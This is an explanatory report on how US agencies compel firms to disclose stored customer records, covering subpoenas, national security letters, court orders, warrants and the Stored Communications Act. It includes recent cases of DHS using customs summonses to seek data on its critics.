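# Legal instruments for compelling firms to hand over stored records: subpoenas, national security letters and court orders

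## What kinds of legal demand can reach a firm's stored records?

Compulsory process is a legal demand that a firm must either obey or contest. In the United States it may be a subpoena, a court order, a search warrant, a national security letter or an inspection under a regulation. Much of it goes to firms that nobody suspects of wrongdoing but that hold records about someone else. For example, a bank has a depositor's checks, a telephone company has a list of the numbers a subscriber called, and a cloud company has the account history of a customer who rents its servers.

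Officials want these records because the firm has already made them. A wireless carrier logs which cell tower each phone connects to so that it can find weak spots in its network, and months later police can use the same log to place a suspect near a robbery. Police with access to such logs don't need to decide in advance whom to follow, as the Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The Court also noted that Google received its first geofence warrant, which seeks data on every phone near a given place at a given time, in 2016. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Subpoenas are even more common. *No Warrant, No Problem* (Ayoub and James, 2026) puts the number Google received in 2025 at more than 50,000.

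### Keeping, reporting and producing

A law may require a firm to keep a record, to report it, or to produce it, and may impose any one of these duties without the others. Under a duty to keep, the firm must make the record or retain it for a set time, but doesn't have to send it to anyone. Under a duty to report, the firm must send the information to the government without being asked, as a bank must when a customer makes a cash transaction of more than $10,000. A duty to produce requires the firm to hand over a record only when an official demands it.

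Some cases fall between reporting and producing existing records. According to The Fulcrum's summary of *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's authority to make companies file reports so it could check whether they were complying with an order. The companies had to write new reports, but only because the Commission demanded them.

A demand for production reaches only records that exist. In July 2025 Google moved its users' Location History, a running log of where each phone has been, from its own servers to their devices. Google says that it can therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. No retention rule prevented the move. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* that police may still look for similar data elsewhere.

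The Stored Communications Act (SCA), a federal statute from 1986, limits when communication and cloud providers may or must disclose customer data. Section 2703 of the Act, titled *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* in the U.S. Code, lets a governmental entity require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while officials seek a court order or other process. The provider does not have to start collecting new records.

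### The instruments

Federal prosecutors rely heavily on the grand jury subpoena. A federal grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime, and it may order a person or firm to testify or hand over documents. In practice, a prosecutor writes the subpoena and no judge reviews it beforehand. A firm can ask a court to quash the subpoena, but such challenges rarely succeed. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a firm that disputes relevance must show there is no reasonable possibility that the documents contain information relevant to the general subject of the investigation. Jurors and prosecutors must keep grand jury matters secret, but the firm is ordinarily free to discuss the subpoena unless a court order or statute forbids it.

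An agency issues an administrative subpoena under one of more than 300 statutes that grant this power, also without needing a judge. *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes critics' view that it is a grand jury subpoena without the safeguards. They argue that no federal prosecutor has to take part, the recipient ordinarily cannot move to quash, and no grand jury stands between the government and the recipient. The recipient can still refuse to comply, then argue its case when the agency asks a court to enforce the demand.

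Two instruments used in criminal investigations need a judge's approval before they are served. An order under section 2703(d) of the SCA compels a communication or cloud provider to disclose customer data once the government has given a court specific facts that justify the request. To get a search warrant, the government must meet a higher standard by showing probable cause and describing particularly what officers may look for. When officers serve a warrant on a provider, the provider's staff usually find the data and send it over, instead of the officers searching its machines themselves.

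National security investigations have their own instruments. A national security letter (NSL) is a written demand for limited kinds of customer records, which officials, chiefly at the FBI, can issue without a judge's approval. Congress put the NSL provision for communication records in the same chapter of the U.S. Code as the rest of the SCA, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018). A foreign intelligence order comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a federal court that sits mostly in secret and usually hears only from the government. The records it can reach depend on the type of order.

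Unlike the other demands, a regulatory inspection need not begin with an investigation of anybody. An agency requires firms to keep certain records and then checks them. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) describes how this exception to the warrant rule, which courts accepted for regulatory purposes, came to matter for customer data once companies such as Uber and Airbnb entered heavily regulated markets. City officials wanted the companies' data about riders, drivers, hosts and guests.

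### Three standards, one set of facts

Most of these demands require one of three showings. The weakest is *relevance*, which means that the information must bear on a matter the official may lawfully investigate. Courts also require that the request not be overbroad or unduly burdensome. A section 2703(d) order requires *specific and articulable facts* showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A warrant requires *probable cause*, a fair probability that a search of a particular place will turn up evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court has long declined to reduce probable cause to a percentage or a checklist.

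Suppose the operator of a website selling counterfeit brake pads rents storage from a cloud firm. Four garages complain to a safety agency that can issue subpoenas. The agency knows nothing about the seller except that the site runs on the cloud firm's servers. It can already show that the name of whoever pays for the account is directly relevant to a matter within its authority, and it need not suspect any particular person. It probably could not demand the names of all the cloud firm's customers, since nearly all of them have nothing to do with brake pads.

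A criminal investigator now takes over and wants the account's sign-in logs for March. The investigator has bought two sets of pads, a laboratory has found forged trademarks on both, and the seller's confirmation emails came from the account on March 4 and March 19. These are specific and articulable facts, and a judge could reasonably conclude from them that the logs would help to show who was running the account on the days of the sales. A hunch that the site is crooked would not be enough.

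The investigator also wants to read the files in the account. A careful judge might refuse a warrant on the same facts, because nothing yet shows that the files relate to the pads rather than being the operator's tax returns or holiday photographs. Then a former employee swears that they saw supplier invoices and artwork for the fake labels in the account last month. There is now a fair probability of finding evidence, so a judge could issue a warrant for invoices and label designs, but not for everything the operator ever saved.

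The three standards differ in who applies them as well as in how much they require. A judge reviews the facts before issuing a section 2703(d) order or a warrant. With a subpoena, the official alone first decides whether the records are relevant, and a court reviews that decision only if somebody objects. Congress raised the standard for a section 2703(d) order in 1994. Until then, the government could obtain one by showing reason to believe that the records were relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry.

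### Content and non-content records

What an official must show to obtain a record often depends on whether the record is content. Content is what a customer writes, stores or computes, while non-content records describe the account and its use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual* counts emails, voice mails and word-processing files as content. It also counts an email's subject line, because the subject line conveys part of the message. The recipient's email address is non-content, as is a log of the date, time, user and internet address of each site that someone visited.

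Under the SCA, the government can use a subpoena to obtain a subset of non-content records called basic subscriber information: name, address, session times and durations, length and type of service, account number or network address, and means of payment. For fuller usage records, it generally needs at least a section 2703(d) order. According to the House report on the 1994 amendments, which the U.S. Department of Justice cites, Congress separated the two because transactional records could contain a person's "entire on-line profile." The SCA distinguishes content from non-content by the form of the information rather than its sensitivity, and a year of detailed logs may well reveal more than a single stored document.

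The table compares the instruments in their usual form. Some statutes make exceptions, and a court order can impose secrecy on a demand that is not automatically secret.

| Instrument | Issuer | Required showing | Judge approves first? | Records reached | Secrecy | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena | Prosecutor, in the grand jury's name | Relevance, which courts presume | No | Business records generally; basic subscriber data from SCA providers | Firm may usually speak | Motion to quash |
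| Administrative subpoena | Agency with statutory power | Relevance to an authorized investigation | No | Records within the statute; basic subscriber data from SCA providers | Firm may usually speak | Refuse, then contest enforcement in court; some statutes allow an earlier petition |
| Section 2703(d) order | Court, on a government application | Specific and articulable facts | Yes | Non-content customer records; some content under the statute's text | Court may forbid notice | Prompt motion to quash or modify |
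| Search warrant | Judge or magistrate | Probable cause and particularity | Yes | Content and non-content | Court may seal it or forbid notice | Provider's motion to the court; defendant's later motion to suppress |
| National security letter | Chiefly the FBI | Official's certification of relevance to a national security investigation | No | Limited non-content records that statutes list | FBI may impose a gag by certifying a risk of harm | Petition to a federal court |
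| Foreign intelligence order | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Varies by type; often a link to a foreign power or its agent | Yes | Varies by type | Secret as a rule | Petition to the same court |
| Regulatory inspection | Agency, under a statute or rule | Usually no suspicion of a particular firm | Usually no | Records that the rule makes firms keep | Usually none | Review before any penalty, except in some closely regulated industries |

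### Why customers have weak constitutional protection

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, so criminal investigators generally need a warrant to conduct a search. Under the third-party doctrine, however, a demand for a firm's records about a customer usually does not count as a search of the customer. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips he had voluntarily given his bank, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where the government had used a section 2703(d) order to get a suspect's cell-tower records. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records required a warrant, because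 they revealed so much about a person's life and because nobody who carries a phone can avoid creating them.

*Chatrie* moved that limit further in June 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a geofence warrant to obtain Google's Location History for phones within 150 meters of the bank, and Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Supreme Court held that obtaining the data was a search, rejecting the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to matter and that users had chosen to switch the service on. Five justices joined the opinion, and a sixth, Neil Gorsuch, reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property. The Court left the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant was valid.

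The majority likened Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on a company's servers. It also rejected the idea that an order to produce documents can never be a search, so an official cannot avoid the warrant rule for protected records by sending a subpoena.

How much of the older doctrine survives is disputed. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, thinks that the *Chatrie* ruling dramatically curtails it and that many kinds of government data gathering will need rethinking. But the majority distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* rather than overruling them. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that police still need no warrant for bank records, and complained that the majority had not explained how to classify purchase histories, search histories or payment logs. Tech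 Policy Press, in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, finds a two-part test in the opinion, based on how sensitive the data is and whether the customer shared it so that the firm could use it for its own ends.

On that reading, *Miller* still covers a customer's name and payment details, since the firm needs them to do business, but not the customer's stored files. Detailed usage logs are harder to classify. The firm keeps them to send bills and run its machines, which favors the government, yet a long enough log can show a great deal about what the customer was doing. A customer that is itself a company may also struggle to invoke rulings that rest on the privacy of a person's daily life.

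## What can an agency demand without a judge?

Customers have little constitutional protection for the records that firms keep about them. The main limits on an administrative subpoena are therefore the statute that authorizes it and the court that an agency must ask to enforce it if the recipient refuses.

No agency has a general power to demand documents. Congress grants the power by statute, usually one program at a time, to agencies as different as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The best count of these statutes is still the Justice Department's 2002 figure of about 335, so today's number may well be higher.

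### From statute to contempt

The statute determines who may sign the subpoena, for what kind of investigation, and for which records. An official fills in a form that cites the statute, describes the records and sets a deadline, then serves it on the firm. The firm's lawyers check whether the demand looks valid, and the firm usually hands over the records, in which case no court sees the subpoena. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon told the Washington Post that they nearly always comply unless something bars them, according to Common Dreams' summary of the newspaper's investigation.

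A firm that objects can ask the agency to narrow the demand, or it can refuse. Refusal usually carries no penalty at first, because the agency cannot fine or jail anyone for it and has to ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. The judge typically orders the firm to explain why it should not comply, reads sworn statements from both sides, and decides without a trial. The firm faces fines or the jailing of a responsible officer only if it disobeys the judge's order, which puts it in contempt of court. Under the customs laws, the government may also bar an importer from importing goods while it remains in contempt over a summons.

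A few statutes make it a crime to ignore a subpoena. But in *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), the Supreme Court interpreted the tax penalties as not applying to someone who contests a summons in good faith. The recipient can therefore usually wait for the agency to sue, and the agency may decide the records aren't worth a lawsuit.

An agency that sues to enforce a demand can lose. The Justice Department recently demanded complete voter lists from nearly every state under a Civil Rights Act provision that it must also enforce in court. When a judge dismissed its suit against Georgia, the department had lost 26 of 30 such cases and the other four were pending, CBS News reported in *Judge dismisses Trump administration's lawsuit attempting to obtain Georgia's sensitive voter data*.

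### What the court checks

The modern test comes from three Supreme Court cases. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department wanted a newspaper publisher's records to find out whether the federal wage law covered the company and whether it was paying its workers properly. The publisher argued that the department first had to show that the law applied. The Court ruled that the department needed neither that showing nor probable cause, as long as Congress had authorized the inquiry, the documents were relevant, and the demand was not too broad or vague.

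In *Morton Salt*, a 1950 case on compliance reports, the Supreme Court set out the test that courts still recite. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that an agency may investigate because it suspects a violation "or even just because it wants assurance" that there is none.

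The third case, *United States v. Powell* (1964), concerned an IRS summons for records of a laundry company whose tax returns the agency had already examined. The Court again declined to require probable cause. The IRS had to show that it had a legitimate purpose, that the records might be relevant to it, that it did not already have them, and that it had followed the steps the tax code required. The Court added that a judge may not enforce a summons issued for an improper purpose, such as harassing taxpayers or pressing them to settle some other dispute.

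Lower courts have combined these rulings into a general test. They ask whether the agency has a lawful purpose and followed its own required procedure, whether the records are relevant, and whether the demand is definite enough to obey and not unduly burdensome. Undue burden is hard to prove. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company must expect some expense and disruption, and that to escape a subpoena on this ground it has to show that compliance would seriously hinder its normal business.

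The government's burden is low, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, and a sworn statement from the investigator often meets it. Under *United States v. Clarke* (2014), a recipient who alleges bad faith may question the responsible IRS agents only after pointing to specific facts that plausibly suggest it. One reason for this deference is that agencies issue subpoenas near the start of an investigation, before anyone can say which documents will matter. A strict relevance test would require the agency to know what the records show before seeing them. Courts also reason that a demand for records is not an accusation, and that a company in a regulated business should expect officials to look at its books.

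These reasons fit the companies in the three cases, which were all fighting over records of their own conduct. They fit less well when a telephone company holds the records and the investigation concerns a subscriber. The company may have little reason to fight the subpoena, and the subscriber may not know about it. Ayoub and James call the constitutional doctrine behind these subpoenas outdated.

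### Homeland Security's demands for data on its critics

Since early 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used administrative subpoenas to seek data on people who criticize or monitor its immigration enforcement. It has relied on two statutes. The first, 8 U.S.C. 1225(d), lets immigration officers demand documents about a person's right to enter or stay in the country, or about other matters relevant to enforcing immigration law. The second, 19 U.S.C. 1509, is a customs law that lets officials issue summonses to check import declarations, determine who owes duties or penalties, and make sure that people obey the laws the Customs Service administers.

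The customs law is narrower than that list of purposes suggests. ACLU of DC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on behalf of a Google user, reads the law's definition of records as covering only documents that the law requires people to keep about imports and exports, and records that officials have probable cause to believe pertain to banned imports. A social media account would rarely fit either description.

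No full count of the demands is public. Experts told the Washington Post that DHS issues thousands of administrative subpoenas of all kinds each year. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Google, Reddit, Discord and Meta had received hundreds from DHS in recent months. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026) gives two firmer figures. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a part of DHS, sent nearly 500 to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020, and DHS sent 21 to Reddit in the second half of 2025. Trujillo acknowledges that some were routine, so it is impossible to tell from the totals alone how often the department misused the power.

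On October 30, 2025, a 67-year-old retiree in Philadelphia, who later sued as Jon Doe, read about the government's attempt to deport an Afghan asylum seeker. He emailed the DHS lawyer handling the case, urging the department to "apply principles of common sense and decency." About four hours later, DHS sent Google a subpoena under the immigration statute. DHS demanded the time and length of each of Doe's online sessions since September 1, his internet and home addresses, the Google services he used, and his credit card, driver's license and Social Security numbers.

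Two and a half weeks after that, two DHS agents and a police officer came to Doe's home to question him about the email. According to Common Dreams, the agents said the email had not clearly broken any law. They suggested the lawyer may have felt threatened because Doe had mentioned the Taliban and used the phrase "Russian roulette."

The Google user in the ACLU of DC's case is a Canadian who posts under a pseudonym. On January 30, 2026, he published a post disparaging ICE that drew nearly 96,000 views. Five days later, DHS sent Google a customs summons for five months of data, including all records relating to his account, any location information, and all available activity logs. He had not entered the United States since 2015 and, according to his complaint, had imported and exported nothing in that period. Google had not complied when he sued in May, but it would not promise to withhold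 the records indefinitely.

### A journalist's telephone logs

Georgia Fort's case shows what can happen after a judge refuses a warrant. Prosecutors charged Fort, a Minnesota journalist, along with the former CNN anchor Don Lemon and others, over a protest inside a St. Paul church on January 18, 2026. Fort says she was there only to report. In February a DHS agent applied for warrants for information about several defendants' YouTube and iPhone accounts, and Magistrate Judge John Docherty refused. Reason's *Rejected Search Warrant Applications Raise Further Questions About the Federal Case* (2026) describes how the agent had tried to show probable cause by referring the judge to the indictment. Docherty read the indictment anyway and found nothing in it to support probable cause.

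When the government tried again in March, Docherty told it to notify the journalists first, so that they could object under the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that restricts searches for journalists' materials. The government withdrew the applications. In April, without telling Fort, DHS sent customs summonses to Google for information about her YouTube channel and to T-Mobile for six months of her call and text logs. Her lawyers describe these events in *Defendant Georgia Ellyse Fort's Expedited Motion for Return or Impoundment* (2026).

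T-Mobile produced logs of more than 10,000 calls and texts. Google refused, saying that the customs law covers banned merchandise and that it lacked sufficient reason to think the request concerned any. Fort learned of T-Mobile's disclosure in July, when prosecutors turned over their evidence. Prosecutors had also given the logs to the 37 other defendants, so dozens of people now had records of Fort's contacts with confidential sources.

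The request to Google also covered accounts with no part in the prosecution, including those of Megyn Kelly and the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Investigators also used a grand jury subpoena in April to seek information about Fort's and Lemon's YouTube accounts, but dropped the demand in May, the Tracker reports in *Reporters' YouTube accounts subpoenaed; orders later dropped*. Within three months, the government had tried three instruments to get much the same information. The warrant applications, which failed, were the only ones that needed a judge's approval in advance.

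DHS has also sought records about groups of people. It asked for detailed personal information on about 7,000 workers at a Minnesota health system whose staff had protested against ICE's presence in a hospital. The New Republic reports in *DHS Spied on Labor Unions During Anti-ICE Protests in Minnesota* that the department also subpoenaed more than three years of financial records from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. DHS was investigating whether unions and advocacy groups had aided protesters.

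DHS would not discuss its methods with the Press Freedom Tracker, but government lawyers have said in court that they want the information to keep immigration agents safe. In Fort's case, prosecutors deny any wrongdoing. They argue that the Privacy Protection Act doesn't cover Fort because she is a suspect, and that Docherty's order rested on a mistaken view of the law. They also told her lawyers that nobody had reviewed the T-Mobile logs and that they would keep the logs separate until the court decided her motion.

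Fort's lawyers reply that the exception for suspects is narrower than prosecutors claim, and that the government should have asked a court to review the order if it disagreed. Google's objection doesn't depend on the dispute over press protections, since the records still have no evident connection to imports. Threats against agents are a proper subject for a criminal investigation, but prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena for that and don't need a customs law.

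### Why withdrawals leave the law unsettled

On February 2, 2026, Jon Doe asked a federal court in California to quash the subpoena. Three days later DHS told Google that it was withdrawing the demand and had closed its investigation. The court never ruled on Doe's arguments, although the Davis Vanguard reported that it had sided with him. His lawyers dismissed the case themselves, explaining in the ACLU's *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i)* (2026) that nothing was left to quash. By their count, it was the fifth such challenge in recent months to end with DHS withdrawing its demand.

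DHS held out much longer in one of the other cases. In September 2025 it sent Meta two customs summonses demanding the identities of the people behind Montco Community Watch, a group of accounts that post sightings of ICE agents in a Pennsylvania county. DHS withdrew both in January 2026, after the two sides had filed all their briefs and argued before the judge, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026). In March it withdrew a summons to Reddit after a user went to court, according to the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *DHS Withdraws Summons in Resounding Win for First Amendment Rights* (2026).

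Federal courts decide only live disputes. When an agency withdraws a subpoena, the person who challenged it usually has everything a motion to quash could have won, so the case ends without a decision that others can cite. The agency can send the same kind of demand to another firm the next day. Richard Salgado, who once directed Google's responses to law enforcement, calls this "mooting and scooting." A ruling against DHS would give firms a reason to refuse. It wouldn't bind other district judges, so it wouldn't stop the practice everywhere, but an appeal could produce a rule for several states at once.

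If a firm refuses a demand, no court rules on it unless the agency sues. ICE once sent a customs summons to BuzzFeed, which resisted and wrote about it. Days later, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, ICE said it would not enforce the summons.

The Canadian's lawyers have tried to design a case that can survive if DHS withdraws the summons. They challenge the summons and also ask the court to declare that it exceeds the customs law and to forbid DHS from sending similar demands about him. Under the Supreme Court's rules on voluntary cessation, a defendant who stops the disputed conduct after being sued must ordinarily show that it isn't likely to resume. Five withdrawals in a row should make that harder for DHS to show, though the Canadian would still have to persuade a judge that he himself faces a further demand.

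### When courts have found an improper purpose

The Justice Department's demands for medical records produced rulings because the hospitals went to court themselves and the department kept litigating. In 2025 the department announced that it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that provide gender-affirming care to young people. It used 18 U.S.C. 3486, which covers health care fraud investigations, among others. Under that statute, a recipient has until the subpoena's deadline to ask a court to modify or set it aside, and doesn't have to wait for the government to sue.

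Boston Children's Hospital challenged a Justice Department subpoena for 15 categories of material, including personnel files for nearly 2,000 employees and patient records with home addresses and Social Security numbers (Becker's Hospital Review, *Judge blocks Trump administration effort to obtain Boston Children's Hospital records*). On September 9, 2025, Judge Myong Joun quashed the subpoena, finding it was "motivated only by bad faith." The law firm Debevoise, in *Massachusetts Court Quashes DOJ Subpoena Targeting Transgender Care* (2025), attributes that finding partly to the gap between what the government said it was investigating and what it asked for. The government offered no evidence of billing fraud by the hospital, and patients' identities had only a tenuous link to false billing codes.

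Judge Joun also relied on the administration's public statements against the treatment. Courts deciding whether to enforce a subpoena have generally declined to consider such outside evidence of the government's motives, according to Chan, Bonomo and Butze (2025) in *Mass. Ruling May Pave New Avenue To Target Subpoenas*. Other judges nevertheless ruled for Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and for QueerDoc, a telehealth practice, before the end of 2025. In August 2026 the department dropped its appeal over patient records at a Pittsburgh children's hospital, as Ferrarin (2026) reports in *DOJ Drops 3rd Circ. Bid For Pa. Hospital Trans Patient Info*.

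Three days after that report, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the QueerDoc ruling by two votes to one. Judge Carlos Bea wrote that every president has law enforcement priorities, which often follow from the president's policies. On this view, wanting to end a kind of treatment is not an improper purpose when the department is also investigating possible violations of the law. It was the first appeals court decision on these subpoenas, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena of gender-affirming care* (2026). QueerDoc does not have to hand anything over yet, and the case went back to the district court, which still has to consider whether the subpoena is too broad or burdensome.

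The Ninth Circuit also covers California, where the users of Google, Meta and Reddit challenged DHS. The QueerDoc decision will probably make arguments about political motive harder to win there. It is less useful to DHS against the claim that a customs law cannot reach a political critic's email account, because that claim depends on the statute, not on motive. Retaliating against a person for protected speech also differs from choosing which industries to investigate first.

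### Can the customer sue when the firm does not?

A customer can contest a subpoena only if they know about it, and the Constitution does not guarantee them notice. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission does not have to tell the people it is investigating when it subpoenas records about them from others.

For some records held by third parties, Congress has required notice to the person whose records are sought or given that person a way to challenge the demand. The IRS must generally notify a taxpayer when it summons records from a bank or another third party, and the taxpayer can then ask a court to quash the summons. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 lets individuals and small partnerships, but not corporations, challenge many federal demands for their bank records. The customs law requires notice when the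 records are with a customs broker, lawyer or accountant, but not when they are with a telephone or internet company.

Customers therefore depend on the firm to tell them, and to do so quickly. Meta informed the people behind Montco Community Watch 22 days after DHS sent the summonses and gave them ten days to prove that they were fighting the summonses in court, according to International Business Times UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord to Identify Americans*. Google gave Jon Doe seven days to respond but did not include a copy of the subpoena, which he obtained only after a Washington Post reporter contacted the company.

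Customers who do reach a court in time can argue mainly that the agency has exceeded its statute or that the demand violates their own rights, such as the First Amendment right to speak anonymously. In two of the DHS cases, judges responded to such claims by temporarily barring Meta from handing over data. DHS then withdrew its demands, so those cases leave open how far a customer's right to challenge a subpoena extends.

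The government can argue that a subpoena harms nobody until a court enforces it, so a lawsuit before then is premature. That argument is stronger against the firm, which can protect itself by refusing, than against a customer, who cannot refuse and is harmed once the firm complies.

A dispute over Rhode Island Hospital may clarify who else can object. The state's Child Advocate, an official who represents children's interests, went to court over the Justice Department's subpoena for patient records, although the hospital was the recipient. The First Circuit's order in *In re Motion to Quash Administrative Subpoena to Rhode Island Hospital* (2026) shows that the government appealed. The appeal was still under way in late July. Fort can seek a remedy only after the fact, and has asked the judge in her criminal case to impound the logs or order every copy destroyed.

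### The case for the power, and proposals to limit it

Investigators often need records before they can meet any higher standard. Suppose a website reports that somebody uploaded images of child abuse from a particular internet address at a particular minute. The internet provider may delete its log of who was using that address after only a few months. With a subpoena, investigators can quickly get the subscriber's name, then gather enough evidence to seek a warrant for the home. DHS's customs summons form has a box for child exploitation cases, which suggests that the department has long used the power well beyond cargo and duties. Many civil agencies also have no grand jury to turn to, so without subpoenas they would have to rely on whatever a company chose to show them.

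Little of this applies when an agency uses a customs law to demand a critic's location history. Restricting only such demands would therefore hinder ordinary investigations less than requiring a judge's approval for every subpoena.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has asked the DHS Inspector General to count the customs summonses that DHS issued over the previous 18 months for matters unrelated to customs, duties or taxes, and to recommend safeguards. An audit would show how often this misuse happens, which outsiders can't measure, but it may not change much by itself. The Inspector General examined the same power in 2017, after officials had used it to try to identify who ran a critical Twitter account. He found improper uses and recommended reforms, but DHS later sent the summonses described above.

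The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press wants DHS to adopt rules like those the Justice Department issued in 2022, which barred most subpoenas for journalists' records. An agency could adopt such rules without Congress, but a later administration can undo them just as easily. Attorney General Pam Bondi loosened the Justice Department's rules in 2025.

Customers would get reliable notice only if legislation required it, and the tax and banking laws already provide a model. A customer with a fixed period to object could challenge the agency's authority before the firm disclosed anything, and investigators could ask a judge for a delay where notice would endanger someone or lead a suspect to destroy evidence. Notice would have given Fort a chance to object before T-Mobile handed over six months of her call records, though DHS could still withdraw a subpoena as soon as someone challenged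 it.

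## Which cloud records does the Stored Communications Act protect, and how strongly?

T-Mobile could answer the summons for Georgia Fort's call logs because the Stored Communications Act (SCA) puts telephone connection records in its least protected tier, where a valid administrative subpoena is enough. The same summons could not have obtained the contents of her text messages. An agency that wants data from a communication or cloud provider must satisfy both the statute that gives it subpoena power and the SCA, which limits what any subpoena can obtain.

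Google could also have cited the SCA to refuse the parts of DHS's demand that sought the Canadian critic's location information and all of his activity logs, even if the customs law had covered them. Neither is on the Act's list of records available by subpoena.

How strongly the Act protects a record depends on whether the firm provides an electronic communication service, a remote computing service, or neither, whether it serves the public, whether the record is the content of a communication, and whether the firm is volunteering the record or the government is compelling its disclosure.

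### Is the provider covered?

An electronic communication service (ECS) lets its users send or receive communications. Telephone companies and email providers are standard examples. A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public computer storage or processing over an electronic communications system. Congress had in mind the time-sharing firms of the 1980s, which let customers run jobs on a distant computer, but the definition also fits modern cloud storage companies well.

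Many online businesses provide neither an electronic communication service nor a remote computing service, the two kinds of service the SCA covers. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that Amazon was a shop that used someone else's communication service. Another court reached a similar result for the airline JetBlue, which stored passengers' itineraries only so that it could sell them flights. The SCA doesn't restrict demands for records like these, so an ordinary subpoena is enough to obtain them.

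The classification depends on the service, so one company can be an ECS for some data, an RCS for other data, and neither for the rest. In its manual on electronic evidence, the U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask what role the provider played for the particular communication they want.

A service is open to the public if anyone who pays the fee and follows the sign-up procedure can use it. An employer's email system is not. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), UOP gave its outside consultants email accounts on its own network. After the two firms fell out, UOP passed the consultants' emails to the Wall Street Journal. The consultants sued under the SCA and lost because UOP did not offer email to the public.

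Suppose police suspect a sailing club's treasurer of stealing membership fees and think the treasurer keeps the real financial records in a cloud storage account. Anyone can buy such an account, so the storage company is a remote computing service (RCS) and the whole Act applies. If the club had kept the files on a server in its own office, only the Fourth Amendment and the ordinary rules for subpoenas and warrants would apply.

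### What a provider may volunteer

A detective who simply phones the storage company and asks for the treasurer's billing details should get nothing, because Section 2702 forbids a provider that serves the public from giving customer records to a governmental entity unless an exception applies. The ban on disclosing content is wider and covers disclosure to anyone.

Consent is the simplest exception. If the treasurer agrees, the company may hand over both records and files. A company may also disclose data as needed to run the service or protect its own rights or property, for example when a customer is defrauding it. Separate exceptions allow reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

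The emergency exception lets a provider disclose data to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If the treasurer had threatened to kill the club's chair and then vanished, the company could immediately tell police where the latest sign-in came from. The exception does not require disclosure, so the company could also decline.

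Congress has loosened this exception. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that the 2001 version for customer records required a reasonable belief in *immediate* danger. In 2006 Congress changed the requirement to a good-faith belief and dropped the word "immediate". The Attorney General must tell two congressional committees each year how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures about, so they can notice a sudden rise.

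The ban on volunteering customer records has a large gap because it applies only to disclosures to government. The SCA wouldn't stop the storage company from selling the treasurer's usage records to a private data broker, or the broker from selling them to the police. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) suggests that Congress may want to reconsider the Act in light of such purchases. The Justice Department has also taken the position that providers may share aggregate data with the government if it doesn't identify any customer.

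### Preservation letters

The detective can't get the records just by asking, but a preservation request under section 2703(f) requires the company to keep existing records for up to 180 days. The detective doesn't need a judge's approval or any grounds for suspicion. The Act doesn't prescribe a form for the request, and the Justice Department's manual says a phone call should be enough, though it recommends putting the request in writing.

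These letters matter because the SCA does not set how long providers must keep account records. In the manual's example, a crime occurs on Day 1 and agents learn of it on Day 28. They obtain a warrant on Day 32, but the provider had already deleted the records on Day 30 as a matter of routine.

A preservation letter can require a provider to keep a copy of an entire account, including years of private files, for half a year before anyone has shown a reason to look at it. Defendants have argued that this amounts to seizing their property. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), where the user could still use the account while the provider kept a copy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the decision leaves open what limits apply to such requests, given how much more providers store now than in 1986.

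### What a subpoena reaches

Once the records are safe, the detective can ask a prosecutor for a grand jury subpoena. An administrative or trial subpoena would also work, but a federal court in California held in *FTC v. Netscape* (2000) that the government can't use an ordinary civil discovery subpoena. Under section 2703(c)(2) of the U.S. Code, a subpoena reaches only basic subscriber information, which includes the customer's name, session times, telephone connection records, means of payment (including card and bank account numbers), and "any temporarily assigned network address."

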